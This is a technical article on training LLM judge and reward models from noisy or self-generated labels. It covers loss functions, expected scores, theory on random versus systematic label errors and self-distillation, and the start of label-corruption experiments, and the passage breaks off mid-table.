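# Training LLM judge models on noisy or self-generated scores

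## How a judge model is trained on scores

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually text that another language model wrote. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, to pick the best of many candidate answers, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where training makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. Any capable chat model can judge from a prompt alone. But a smaller model fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of judging costs less to run, and *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that it often does better than a large model that is only prompted.

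Those examples need labels, meaning scores or verdicts for the model to imitate, and correct labels are hard to get. Many judges therefore learn from labels that they or another model produced, and some of these labels are wrong. The model that supplies the labels is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student judge.

### What goes in and what comes out

In the simplest format, pointwise judging, the judge receives a question, one response and grading instructions (a rubric), and returns a number. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis et al., 2024), a method for training chat models with few human labels, uses a rubric that runs from 0 ("unusable") to 10 ("outstanding"), with a sentence describing each score in between.

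Pairwise judging is the more common format. The judge receives a question Q and two responses, R1 and R2, and returns a verdict V on which is better. Singh and colleagues write this as (Q, R1, R2) → (C, V), where C is an optional chain of thought that the judge writes before its verdict. A pointwise judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a score. The prompt may include a reference answer, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may fail.

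Scoring two responses shows how good the judge thinks each one is as well as which it prefers, while a pairwise verdict gives only the preference. Pairwise judges also have a known position bias, meaning that the verdict sometimes changes when the two responses are swapped. The usual remedy is to run the judge on both orders and average the results.

### Where the labels come from

A clean label is one that a study treats as correct, usually because an expert gave it or because the question has a checkable answer. Mathematics and code provide many questions with checkable answers. For most other writing, a person has to read the responses, and difficult material requires an expert. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues add in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) that human judgments become outdated because they were made on the outputs of older, weaker models.

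Human annotators also disagree, so often that *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) put the accuracy ceiling of some older human-preference test sets at 60 to 70%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that most comparisons between models show such small margins that settling them would take far more judgments than researchers typically collect. Expert reasoning is even scarcer, because writing out exemplary reasoning takes much more effort than giving a number. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a project on grading critiques of philosophical and strategic arguments, had a few hundred expert ratings to train on and few expert comments to go with them.

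The most common substitute for human labels is a larger model's judgments. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) lists the training recipes of fourteen open judges. Among the early ones, Prometheus and JudgeLM were each trained on about 100,000 examples with GPT-4's judgments, while a judge built on the chat model Vicuna was trained on 20,000 human votes. Model labels are used largely because they are cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

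The teacher can also be an identical copy of the student, as in ALMA, where the judge later trained on its own scores. Or it can be weaker than the student, a case researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. This case matters most when the model being trained is already the best one available.

### Hard labels, soft labels and the training loss

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a single digit is normally one token. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far those probabilities are from a target.

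With a hard label, the target is one score or verdict. If x is the input, y the label and p(y | x) the probability that the student judge gives to y, the standard loss is the cross-entropy:

L = −log p(y | x)

The loss equals 0.69 when the student gives the labelled digit a probability of 0.5, falls to 0.11 at 0.9, and reaches zero only at 1. If the training example includes written reasoning s, the loss becomes −log p(s, y | x), which sums the same term over every token of the reasoning and the score. The score is then one token among perhaps hundreds. Zangooei and colleagues leave the prompt tokens out of the sum so that the student learns only to write judgments.

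Cross-entropy on a hard label ignores the order of the digits. As Chiang, Lee and Lukasik point out in *TRACT* (2025), when the true score is 1, the loss is no higher if the student puts probability on 5 than if it puts the same probability on 2.

A soft label replaces the single target with a probability distribution q over the possible scores k:

L = −Σ q(k) log p(k | x)

This loss is lowest when p equals q, so the student learns to reproduce the spread of scores in q rather than to be certain of one score. A hard label is the special case where q puts all the probability on one score.

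Soft labels come from either the teacher model's uncertainty or a spread that researchers add. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities that their teacher gave to "1" and "2" in a pairwise comparison, averaged them over both orders, and trained on the result, for instance [0.6, 0.4]. A hard label would have recorded that near-tie as a clear win. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* instead uses a bell curve centred on the human rating. For a rating of 7 and a standard deviation of one point, the target is about 0.40 on 7, 0.24 each on 6 and 8, and 0.05 each on 5 and 9. Training on this target penalizes near misses less than larger errors. But if every item gets a curve of the same width, the labels don't show which items were hard to grade.

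### The expected score

The student's probabilities are useful after training too. Most people read a judge's score as the digit it prints, which is usually the most likely one. The expected score uses the whole distribution instead, weighting each digit by its probability:

E = Σ k · p(k | x), for k = 0, 1, …, 9

Take two answers to the same question, with made-up probabilities:

| Digit | 0–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
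|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |

The most likely digit is 7 for both, so a judge that prints it declares a tie. The expected scores are

A: 6(0.10) + 7(0.50) + 8(0.30) + 9(0.10) = 7.4

B: 4(0.10) + 5(0.15) + 6(0.25) + 7(0.45) + 8(0.05) = 6.2

and A wins by more than a point. Nothing about the model has changed, only the way of reading it.

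Ties of this sort are common. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges from 2024. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, tied on 35% of pairs when its most likely score on a nine-point scale was used. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also reports that scoring from the distribution usually beats using the single decoded score.

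Written reasoning makes the expected score a little less informative, because after reasoning, a judge tends to put nearly all its probability on one digit. Leaving the reasoning out often improved pointwise scoring with the 2024 models, but it may not help with newer ones. In a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, both Qwen 3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked critiques somewhat better with reasoning than without.

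The loss can also use the expected score E directly, as the squared error (E − y)². Suppose the true score y is 1 and the student gives that digit a probability of 0.6. If the remaining 0.4 goes to 2, E is 1.4 and the squared error is 0.16. If it goes to 5, E is 2.6 and the squared error is 2.56. Cross-entropy is 0.51 in both cases. However, very different distributions can have the same average, so a student can hit a target of 0.5 by splitting its probability evenly between 0 and 1, or by putting 0.9 on 0 and 0.1 on 5. Chiang and colleagues keep a cross-entropy term alongside the squared error. The bell-curve target avoids the problem by specifying the whole distribution.

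### Random and systematic noise

Random noise is label error that does not depend on the content being judged. For example, a script might choose one label in ten at random and replace it with a different random digit. Systematic noise follows a pattern, such as a teacher model adding a point to the score of every answer longer than 300 words. Random errors may partly cancel out over many examples, but the length error recurs with every long answer, and nothing in the student's training labels distinguishes it from a real standard of quality.

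Researchers who add noise on purpose use both random errors and errors that depend on the input. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, use "symmetric" noise, which replaces the right option with any other at equal probability, and "confusable-pair" noise, which always replaces it with the wrong option that their clean models rate most probable. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares random flips with the errors of a dissenting human annotator, whose mistakes depend on the text.

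Real teachers make both random and systematic errors. A teacher that samples its output may give the same answer a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) classes this as random error, and a tendency to score higher than human annotators as systematic error. Systematic errors are likely to be common. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that Llama-3-70B's mistakes on a text-classification task, unlike randomly injected ones, reflected relationships between the classes. A student that learns well despite random label flips may therefore still do badly when trained on a teacher's labels.

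### When the teacher is a copy of the student

Training a judge on its own output sounds circular. Whether it is depends on what else enters the loop.

In plain self-distillation, a judge model is trained on its own scores without any check on which are right. Yasunaga and colleagues did this by first fine-tuning a judge on 4,000 human-scored responses. The judge then scored 20,000 synthetic prompt-response pairs, and they trained it further on those scores.

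Self-training with filtering checks the judge's labels against an outside test. The judge labels unlabelled data (these are called pseudo-labels), the researchers discard some of the labels, and the judge trains on the rest, usually for several rounds. For their Self-Taught Evaluator, Wang and colleagues had a model answer an instruction and then write a good answer to a slightly different one, which should be a bad answer to the original. This gave each pair an intended winner without human labelling. The judge produced 15 judgments on each pair. The researchers kept one that chose the intended winner, dropped the pair if none did, and retrained the original model on the judgments they kept. The intended verdicts add new information, but they are reliable only to the extent that the second answers really are worse.

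A self-teacher is the same model as its student, but its prompt includes extra information, such as a reference answer, that helps it score more accurately. Training the student on the self-teacher's outputs is meant to teach it to score that way without the extra information.

Some recipes mix these sources. Chiang and colleagues train the student on reasoning written by a fine-tuned copy of itself, but they discard the copy's scores and keep those from the teacher, GPT-4.

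### How to measure a judge

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better response. A pointwise judge scores the two responses separately, and the one with the higher score counts as its pick. Researchers often count a tie as half a point, and random guessing gives 50%. Consistent accuracy is a stricter version that requires the judge to pick the better response whichever order the two are shown in.

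When the clean labels are scores, the usual measure is correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight-line relation to the human ones. Spearman's compares only the rankings, and Kendall's counts how many pairs of items the judge and the humans put in the same order. A constant error affects none of them, so a judge that scores every item exactly two points too high still correlates perfectly. Correlation is also computed over a set of scores, so it can't serve directly as a loss on single examples. Squared error can be used instead, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove in *REAL* (2026) that the predictor with the lowest squared error also has the highest possible Pearson correlation.

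The benchmark that comes up most often in this field is RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues built for reward models (models that output a single number as a training signal) and which others soon applied to judges. It holds 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four categories:

| Category | Pairs | What the judge has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough, correct answer from a clearly weaker one |
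| Chat Hard | 456 | Subtly different answers, many written to fool LLM judges |
| Safety | 740 | Proper refusals from harmful answers, and helpful answers from needless refusals |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct mathematics and code from versions with errors |

The overall score is normally the mean of the four category scores, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). The original version also included a set of older preference tests at half weight, so overall scores from different papers do not always match.

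RewardBench is now too easy for the best models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reported top scores above 95% on it. Average scores are about 20 points lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025). *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that most of RewardBench 2's 1,865 cases set one good response against three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% on those cases.

All these measures depend on whose labels the test set contains, and it is easy to mistake agreement with the teacher for agreement with clean labels. Suppose a teacher picks the better response in 80% of pairs, and a student matches the teacher in 90%. The student could be correct in anywhere from 70% of pairs, if it disagrees only where the teacher was right, to 90%, if it disagrees only where the teacher was wrong. A perfect copy of the teacher would be correct in 80%. A perfect judge would agree with the teacher in only 80% of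 pairs, so it would score lower than the student on a test set with the teacher's labels.

Such test sets are common. In TRACT, GPT-4 scored both the training data and one of the four test sets. Khan and Misri acknowledge that "every label is a model opinion" in their data. As a check, they had a model from another family relabel the test items, though both models could make the same mistake. Lee and colleagues went further and compared their teacher's labels with human preferences. Even RewardBench relied on GPT-4 to decide which response was correct for some of the Chat Hard prompts, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* warns that this favours models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

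## What theory says about learning from wrong or self-generated labels

A student judge can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, or it can reproduce their mistakes. The outcome depends mostly on whether the errors are spread evenly across the inputs or concentrated in some of them.

### Random flips weaken a preference but keep its direction

Let η be the probability that a clean label favours the first of two responses. A script then flips each label with probability ε, whatever the responses contain. A noisy label favours the first response if the clean label did and the script left it alone, or if the clean label favoured the second response and the script flipped it. The probability of this is

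η̃ = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = (1 − 2ε)η + ε

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½)

Flips therefore shrink every preference's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, and no preference crosses 0.5 while ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.3, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and 0.6 becomes 0.54. A judge that learned these noisy probabilities exactly would pick the same winner in every pair as one that learned the clean probabilities, but with less confidence.

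The price is data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, guarantees that a majority vote over n independent labels is right with 99% probability once n reaches about 2.3/m², where m is the distance from one half. For η = 0.9, that means 15 clean labels, or 90 labels from a source that flips 30% of them. The ratio between the two is 1/(1 − 2ε)², and it climbs steeply:

| Flip rate ε | A preference of 0.9 becomes | Labels needed, relative to clean ones |
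|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.56 times |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 2.78 times |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 6.25 times |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 100 times |

A judge model learns from many similar pairs, so in practice the extra labels it needs come from additional pairs, not from labeling the same pair 90 times.

Numerical scores behave in much the same way. If a script replaces a score with a random digit from 0 to 9 with probability ε, an expected score E becomes (1 − ε)E + 4.5ε. This moves expected scores closer to 4.5 but keeps them in the same order. At ε = 0.3, for example, an 8 becomes 6.95 and a 7 becomes 6.25.

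The loss from random errors may be smaller still once the judge is in use. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much a model can gain when optimised against a reward model trained on M comparisons. In the paper's theory, the gain grows roughly as the square root of log M until it reaches a limit set by how far the model may drift from its starting point. Random labelling errors, which in this setting are most common on close pairs, change the constant in the paper's lower bound but not the growth rate. Because growth is this slow, losing data has little effect. Going from 62,500 comparisons to 10,000, a factor of 6.25, lowers √(log M) by only 9%.

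### Errors concentrated on one kind of input

If the flip rate depends on the input, the formula still holds for each input separately, with ε(x) in place of ε, but the student can learn wrong labels even when the average error rate is low.

Suppose a tenth of the data consists of pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one. The teacher gets 80% of these pairs wrong and errs at random on 5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5%, which looks respectable. But when a clean label would favour the short answer in such a pair with probability 0.9, the teacher's label favours it with probability (1 − 1.6) × 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.26. More data brings the student's prediction for these pairs closer to 0.26 rather than 0.9.

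The student can end up more accurate than the teacher but with a worse length bias. Suppose every pair has one correct verdict, and the student has unlimited data and can learn the pattern. It then gives whichever verdict the teacher gives more often on each kind of pair. On most of the data, this removes the teacher's 5% of random errors. On the short-against-long pairs, where the teacher is wrong 80% of the time, the student is wrong every time. Its overall accuracy is 90%, compared with the teacher's 87.5%. If the teacher's 12.5% of errors had been spread randomly across all pairs, the student would have reached 100%.

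A student model too simple to recognise the pattern could avoid some of this, since it would treat the short-against-long pairs like all the others. Language models are good at noticing length and style, so they would get little of this protection.

### A guarantee for finite data

The flip-rate derivation assumes that the judge can learn the noisy probabilities. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) proved a guarantee for a model trained on a limited sample for a limited time. They studied preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on preferred and rejected outputs. In their theorem, each output is a single token, so the trained model is in effect a judge that returns one of two verdicts.

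The theorem represents each prompt as a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, taken from the model's last hidden layer. The vectors form two clusters, one for each correct verdict, and each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The parameter γ measures how tightly each cluster concentrates around its centre, and φ is half the angle between the two centres. The N examples are split evenly between the clusters, and each label flips independently with probability ε. Training stops early enough that the boundary between the verdicts has hardly turned from its initial direction.

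If N is at least 25, d is at least 64 and the clusters are far enough apart, the theorem covers every flip rate up to

ε ≤ ½ − C · (2 + γ)/γ · √(log N / N)

where C gets smaller as the clusters move apart. Up to that limit, the model's error rate on new examples is at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²) over the draw of the training data. The flip rate does not appear in this bound on the error.

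More data moves the tolerated flip rate closer to one half, because √(log N / N) falls from 0.083 at 1,000 examples to 0.011 at 100,000. Higher concentration γ also helps, since (2 + γ)/γ is 17 when γ is 1/8 and only 2 when γ is 2. Ignoring logarithms, the data needed to tolerate a flip rate ε grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), where (1 − 2ε)² is the same penalty as in the table above. Halving the concentration therefore roughly quadruples the data needed. The expected error is exactly one half at ε = ½ and approaches that value almost linearly. Accuracy followed a similar curve in the experiments where Im and Li added flips themselves.

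The theorem is best read as an account of which quantities matter and in which direction, because the formula's constants are no use for planning a dataset. The formal version requires both cos φ < γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always below 1/5, and tan φ ≤ √(log N). The first condition puts the cluster centres at least 157 degrees apart. Together the two conditions require log N to exceed 24, or more than 26 billion examples. Im and Li checked the clustering on real features from Llama-3.1-8B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between each example and its cluster's mean. This supports the assumption of tight clusters, but not of such wide separation.

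Im and Li extend the result to labels that are uncertain instead of mistaken. In this setting, a wrong label is most likely when two responses are nearly tied, and becomes less likely as the gap in quality widens. These errors depend on the content, but the better response always gets more than half of the labels, so the model still learns to prefer it. Content-dependent errors do harm where the error rate exceeds one half.

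They also suggest that the theorem would hold if each example had its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε. That can be true only if the flip rates are unrelated to where the examples lie. In the length example, the average flip rate is 12.5%, but the flips all push in the same direction, and the proof relies on the flips having no direction.

### Changing the loss

If developers know the flip rate, they can choose a loss that undoes the flips on average. For a given pair, let ℓ(y) be the ordinary loss under the correct label y and ℓ(ȳ) the loss under the opposite label. The corrected loss ℓ* should average out to the clean loss:

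(1 − ε)ℓ*(y) + εℓ*(ȳ) = ℓ(y)

The same must hold with y and ȳ swapped. Solving the two equations gives

ℓ*(y) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(ȳ)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose a label is flipped with probability ε = 0.3 and the student gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.8. The cross-entropy is 0.22 if the label is correct and 1.61 if it has been flipped. The corrected losses are −0.82 and 2.65 respectively, and their weighted average, 0.7 × (−0.82) + 0.3 × 2.65, is 0.22, the same as the loss on a clean label. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names Robust DPO as a method that builds an unbiased loss of this kind for preference optimisation.

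The correction removes the distortion but doesn't restore the lost information. It widens the gap between the two possible losses from 1.39 to 3.47, a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), and squaring that factor gives the same 6.25 as before. The corrected loss also has no lower limit, so a student that memorises its labels can keep reducing it indefinitely. The correction works only if the assumed flip rate is about right. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developers assume 0.3, a clean preference of 0.9 appears in the labels as 0.74, and the correction turns it into (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.1. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the student becomes certain of a preference that should be 0.9.

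Symmetric losses avoid the need to know ε. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(y) + ℓ(ȳ) always equals the same constant K. With random flips, the average loss R over the data then becomes

(1 − ε)R + ε(K − R) = (1 − 2ε)R + εK

The noisy loss is a rescaled and shifted copy of the clean loss, so the judge with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss. The simplest example is one minus the probability of the labelled verdict, whose values for the two possible verdicts always add up to K = 1. Cross-entropy lacks this property because its two values add up to 1.39 when the student is undecided, and their sum grows without limit as the student becomes confident. A few mislabelled examples that the student confidently rejects can therefore dominate cross-entropy training.

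Using one minus the probability as the loss has a drawback for judges. The loss is linear in that probability, so its minimum always lies at an extreme. A judge trained to convergence on this loss would give the likelier verdict a probability of 1 whether the true preference is 0.55 or 0.95. Its verdicts may be right, but its confidence would carry no information, and neither would an expected score computed from it.

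Nishimori and colleagues also allow the flip rate to depend on whether the first or the second response is better. They show that this is equivalent to a single shared rate, the average of the two weighted by how often each case occurs, because swapping the responses swaps the label. If the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and noise flips none of those labels but half of the others, the shared rate is 0.1. The argument works if the order of the responses is unrelated to their content. It does not cover one of their motivating examples, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, because a student can recognise GPT-4's style in either position.

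### Averaging several scores

Another remedy is to ask the teacher for several scores on the same answer and train on the mean. Suppose each score equals the true score plus a fixed error b, the teacher's bias on that answer, plus a random error with variance σ². The mean of k independent scores has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/k

With σ = 1.5 points, the numbers are:

| Scores averaged | Squared error with no bias | Squared error with a bias of 1 point |
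|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 |

Averaging 25 scores is 25 times as good as using one if the scores are unbiased. With a bias of one point, the first five scores provide most of the benefit, and the next twenty lower the error by only a quarter. Averaging across teachers can also reduce the bias if their biases differ. For example, if one teacher scores an answer 1 point too high and another scores it 0.6 too low, their average is 0.2 too high.

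Squared error counts a constant bias, which leaves the ranking intact, as heavily as a bias towards long answers, which changes it.

A student that minimises squared error learns the mean score of answers it treats as alike, so training averages labels even when each answer has only one. With a fixed budget, labelling more answers once is therefore often a reasonable alternative to labelling fewer answers several times, but neither approach removes b.

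### A judge trained on its own output

Now let the teacher be an exact copy of the student. The copy supplies its full distribution q over the scores as a soft label, and the student's own distribution is p. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the raw number (the logit) that the model computes for score k is

p(k) − q(k)

At the start p equals q, so every gradient is zero and training does not change the judge. If the labels are scores sampled at random from q, individual examples produce nonzero gradients, but these average to zero, so training makes the judge drift randomly.

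Training on hard labels does change the judge. If it gives one response a 0.6 chance of being better and trains on that verdict as though it were certain, the gradient raises the 0.6. The judge becomes more confident in the same verdict, whether or not it is right. For scores, this effect can be harmful. In Section 1, two answers had expected scores of 7.4 and 6.2, but 7 was the most likely digit for both. A judge that trains on its own most likely digits learns to put all its probability on 7 for both answers, so both expected scores become 7.

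Repeated self-training can gradually lead to this situation even if the model has something to learn at first. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proves that further fine-tuning approximates training on the model's own predictions once the model has fitted the previous round of self-generated data and new rounds contain nothing unfamiliar to it.

Training improves the student only if the labels differ from the student's own answers in the right direction. Selecting which labels to keep is one way to achieve this. If a judge is right 60% of the time, and a filter keeps 90% of its correct verdicts but only 30% of the wrong ones, then 82% of the remaining labels are correct. The improvement comes entirely from the filter, since one that kept correct and wrong verdicts at the same rate would leave the labels 60% correct.

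Averaging over several runs can help because a judge that writes out its reasoning may reach a different verdict each time. If it is right in 60% of runs on a pair, the majority of 15 independent runs is right 79% of the time. But if it is right in 40% of runs, the majority is right 21% of the time. Whether majority voting makes the labels more accurate overall depends on which kind of pair is more common. Training on the majority verdicts can teach the judge to reach them in a single run.

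The gradient is not zero with a self-teacher, because the extra information in the teacher's prompt changes q. It is less clear whether the student learns anything general. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the reported gains of two such methods on code, science, tool use and mathematics did not consistently carry over to unseen problems.

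Changing the way labels are sampled also makes q differ from p. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a model that became better at writing code by training on its own samples, with no teacher and no check on correctness. The only change was to the sampling settings, which control how often the model picks unlikely tokens. One bad token can ruin the rest of a long program, so avoiding unlikely tokens may help. A judge that prints a single digit has no later tokens to ruin, and making its distribution sharper does not change which digit is most likely.

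A developer might instead train a judge, have it label data, and then train the original base model or a larger model on those labels. This new student does not begin at p = q and will not reproduce its teacher perfectly. It may fail to copy some of the teacher's errors, particularly the erratic ones. Mathematicians have studied self-distillation most closely in this setting, where the student is refit from a fresh start.

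### Self-distillation as regularisation

Most of the formal results concern ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. The penalty is a form of regularisation, meaning any restraint that keeps a model from fitting its labels too closely. In each independent direction in which the data vary, ridge regression keeps a share h = d/(d + c) of the effect that a fit without the penalty would give, where d measures how much the data vary in that direction and c is the size of the penalty. Fitting the model again to its own predictions keeps h² of that effect, and a third fit keeps h³.

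With c = 0.25, a direction with d = 1 keeps 80% of its effect after one fit and 51% after three. A direction with d = 0.1 keeps 29% after one fit and only 2% after three. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, proved that the same uneven shrinkage occurs for a broad class of nonlinear functions, with a penalty that changes from round to round. Weak directions often contain mostly noise, so the first few rounds can reduce overfitting. Later rounds remove real detail, until the fit collapses to zero. In their experiments with image classifiers, accuracy on new images rose and then fell over successive rounds. They also point out that a model that fits its labels exactly never changes, because its predictions are the labels.

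Mobahi and colleagues discard the original labels after the first fit. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, keep them, and train the student on a mixture with weight ξ on the teacher's predictions and 1 − ξ on the original noisy labels. The share kept in each direction is then (1 − ξ)h + ξh². If the true effect is 1 and random label errors add variance v, the expected squared error is

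(1 − share)² + v · share²

With h = 0.8 and heavy noise (v = 2), the teacher's error is 1.32, and a student trained only on the teacher's predictions (ξ = 1) has an error of 0.95. With the same h and light noise (v = 0.1), the student's error is 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the teacher. Self-distillation reduces variance but increases bias, so it helps when labels are noisy and hurts when they are nearly clean. In the heavy-noise case, the best share is one third, which requires ξ of about 2.9 and therefore a negative weight on the original labels. Das and Sanghavi call this "anti-learning" the labels, and they found that ξ above 1 also worked better on several image datasets with many corrupted labels.

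A larger penalty would have reached a share of one third in a single fit, so self-distillation beats a well-tuned penalty only if different directions need shares that no single penalty can provide. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) shows that each further round, with its own tuned ξ, adds one more adjustable setting. In favourable cases, this cuts the error (beyond the unavoidable noise) by a factor as large as the number of directions. But if the data vary equally in all directions, or the true effect is equally strong in all of them, tuned ridge regression is already as good. On real data, two rounds lowered the squared error from 2.01 to 1.06 for an air-quality dataset but did not lower it for a dataset on household energy use.

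Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026) show in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* that when the data have s directions that stand out from an otherwise uniform background, exactly s rounds of self-distillation give the best predictions of any method that shrinks directions, including ridge regression and gradient descent. Fewer rounds are not enough to match this. When no direction stands out, ridge regression is best. The optimal procedure is unusual in that s of its s + 1 penalties are negative, which means that those fits favor large weights.

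For classification, *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) derives a formula in which each round moves weight from an example's own label to the average label of all examples in its true class, plus a little weight spread evenly over the classes. With two classes and 70% of labels correct, a mislabeled example might start with a weight of 0.6 on its own label, 0.35 on the class average and 0.05 on the even spread. The wrong class then leads by 0.73 to 0.27. By the third round the weights are about 0.22, 0.64 and 0.14, and the right class leads by 0.52 to 0.48, because the correct labels in the class average now outweigh the example's own wrong label.

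Das and Sanghavi prove that, in one setting with between 37.5% and 46.1% of labels flipped at random, the student classifies every example correctly while the teacher gets all the flipped ones wrong. At a flip rate of 40%, the student's accuracy is 100% and the teacher's is 60%. With fewer flips the teacher already makes no mistakes, and with many more the student fails too. The proof relies on restrictive assumptions: the two classes share no features, every two examples in a class are equally similar, and the training set is treated as the whole population. The teacher's 60% is therefore its accuracy on its own training examples, where it had memorised the wrong labels.

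Hard labels can work here too. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves that retraining on them increases accuracy when the given labels are noisy and the classes are well separated, and shows an example where accuracy rises from 89% to 97.67%. This is compatible with the argument that a judge's own verdicts only raise its confidence. The first model's predictions correct many of the wrong labels it was trained on, so they form a cleaner training set, and a second fit to them can place the boundary better for new inputs. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) similarly finds that the best soft labels for the student are more extreme than the model's own probabilities.

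### Where fine-tuned language models differ

Fine-tuned judges don't meet most of the assumptions behind these results. The regression theorems apply to models with fixed features, trained from scratch in each round with an explicit penalty. Fine-tuning usually starts from existing weights, makes a few passes over the data, and changes the features. Mobahi and colleagues connect their theory to neural networks through results for extremely wide networks, but they acknowledge that real networks may not follow the theory.

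LLM judges may also lack the source of the gain in these theorems, where the student improves by discarding label noise that the teacher learned from the same training examples. A judge prompted to score new answers has never seen labels for them, so it has no such noise to discard. The closest match to the theorems is a judge that is fine-tuned on noisy labels and then relabels its own training set, with a fresh copy of the base model trained on the new labels.

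Several of the best results also require the original labels in every round and carefully tuned weights. Pareek and colleagues tuned theirs on held-out data with true labels. A developer whose held-out labels come from the teacher would choose the weights that best reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Lecoiu and colleagues show how to choose the settings from the training data alone, but their method assumes that label errors are unrelated to the inputs.

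The theorems of Das and Sanghavi and of Pareek and colleagues both assume that most examples similar to a mislabeled one have correct labels, so the correct labels can outvote the bad one. This is probably their least realistic assumption for labels from a language model. If a teacher mislabels 80% of the pairs that compare a short answer with a long one, the wrong labels outvote the right ones, and self-distillation will make the other 20% wrong too.

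## Experiments that add known errors to the training labels

Researchers test these predictions by taking a dataset whose labels they treat as clean, corrupting a known share of them with a script, training a model on the result, and testing it on labels they left unchanged. They vary only the error rate between runs, so any change in test performance comes from the added errors or from chance variation.

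Adding known errors to the training labels isolates the effect of one kind of error at one rate. It can't show which errors a real teacher makes, because the researchers chose the error pattern. A result from randomly flipping 20% of the labels applies to a teacher that is right 80% of the time only if that teacher's mistakes are also random.

The "clean" labels also contain errors before any are added. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a tool that flags probable labelling errors on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences between chatbot answers that Anthropic released. Im and Li cite an estimate of 25 to 30% for HH-RLHF. If a quarter of its labels are wrong and a script flips 20% of all the labels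 at random, the model trains on 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35% wrong labels. A test set from the same source would also have a quarter of its labels wrong, so a perfect model would score only 75% on it. Several of the accuracies below come from HH-RLHF and look low partly for this reason.

### Graded preferences replaced at random

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on about 8,700 comparisons from HelpSteer2. Human annotators had graded each comparison on a seven-level scale, from −3 (the first response is much worse) through 0 (a tie) to +3 (much better). The model gives each response a reward, and training also learns the cut-off points at which a difference in reward counts as a slight, moderate or strong preference. The researchers then replaced a share of the grades with levels drawn at random, and scored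 the resulting models on RewardBench:

| Grades replaced | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.843 |
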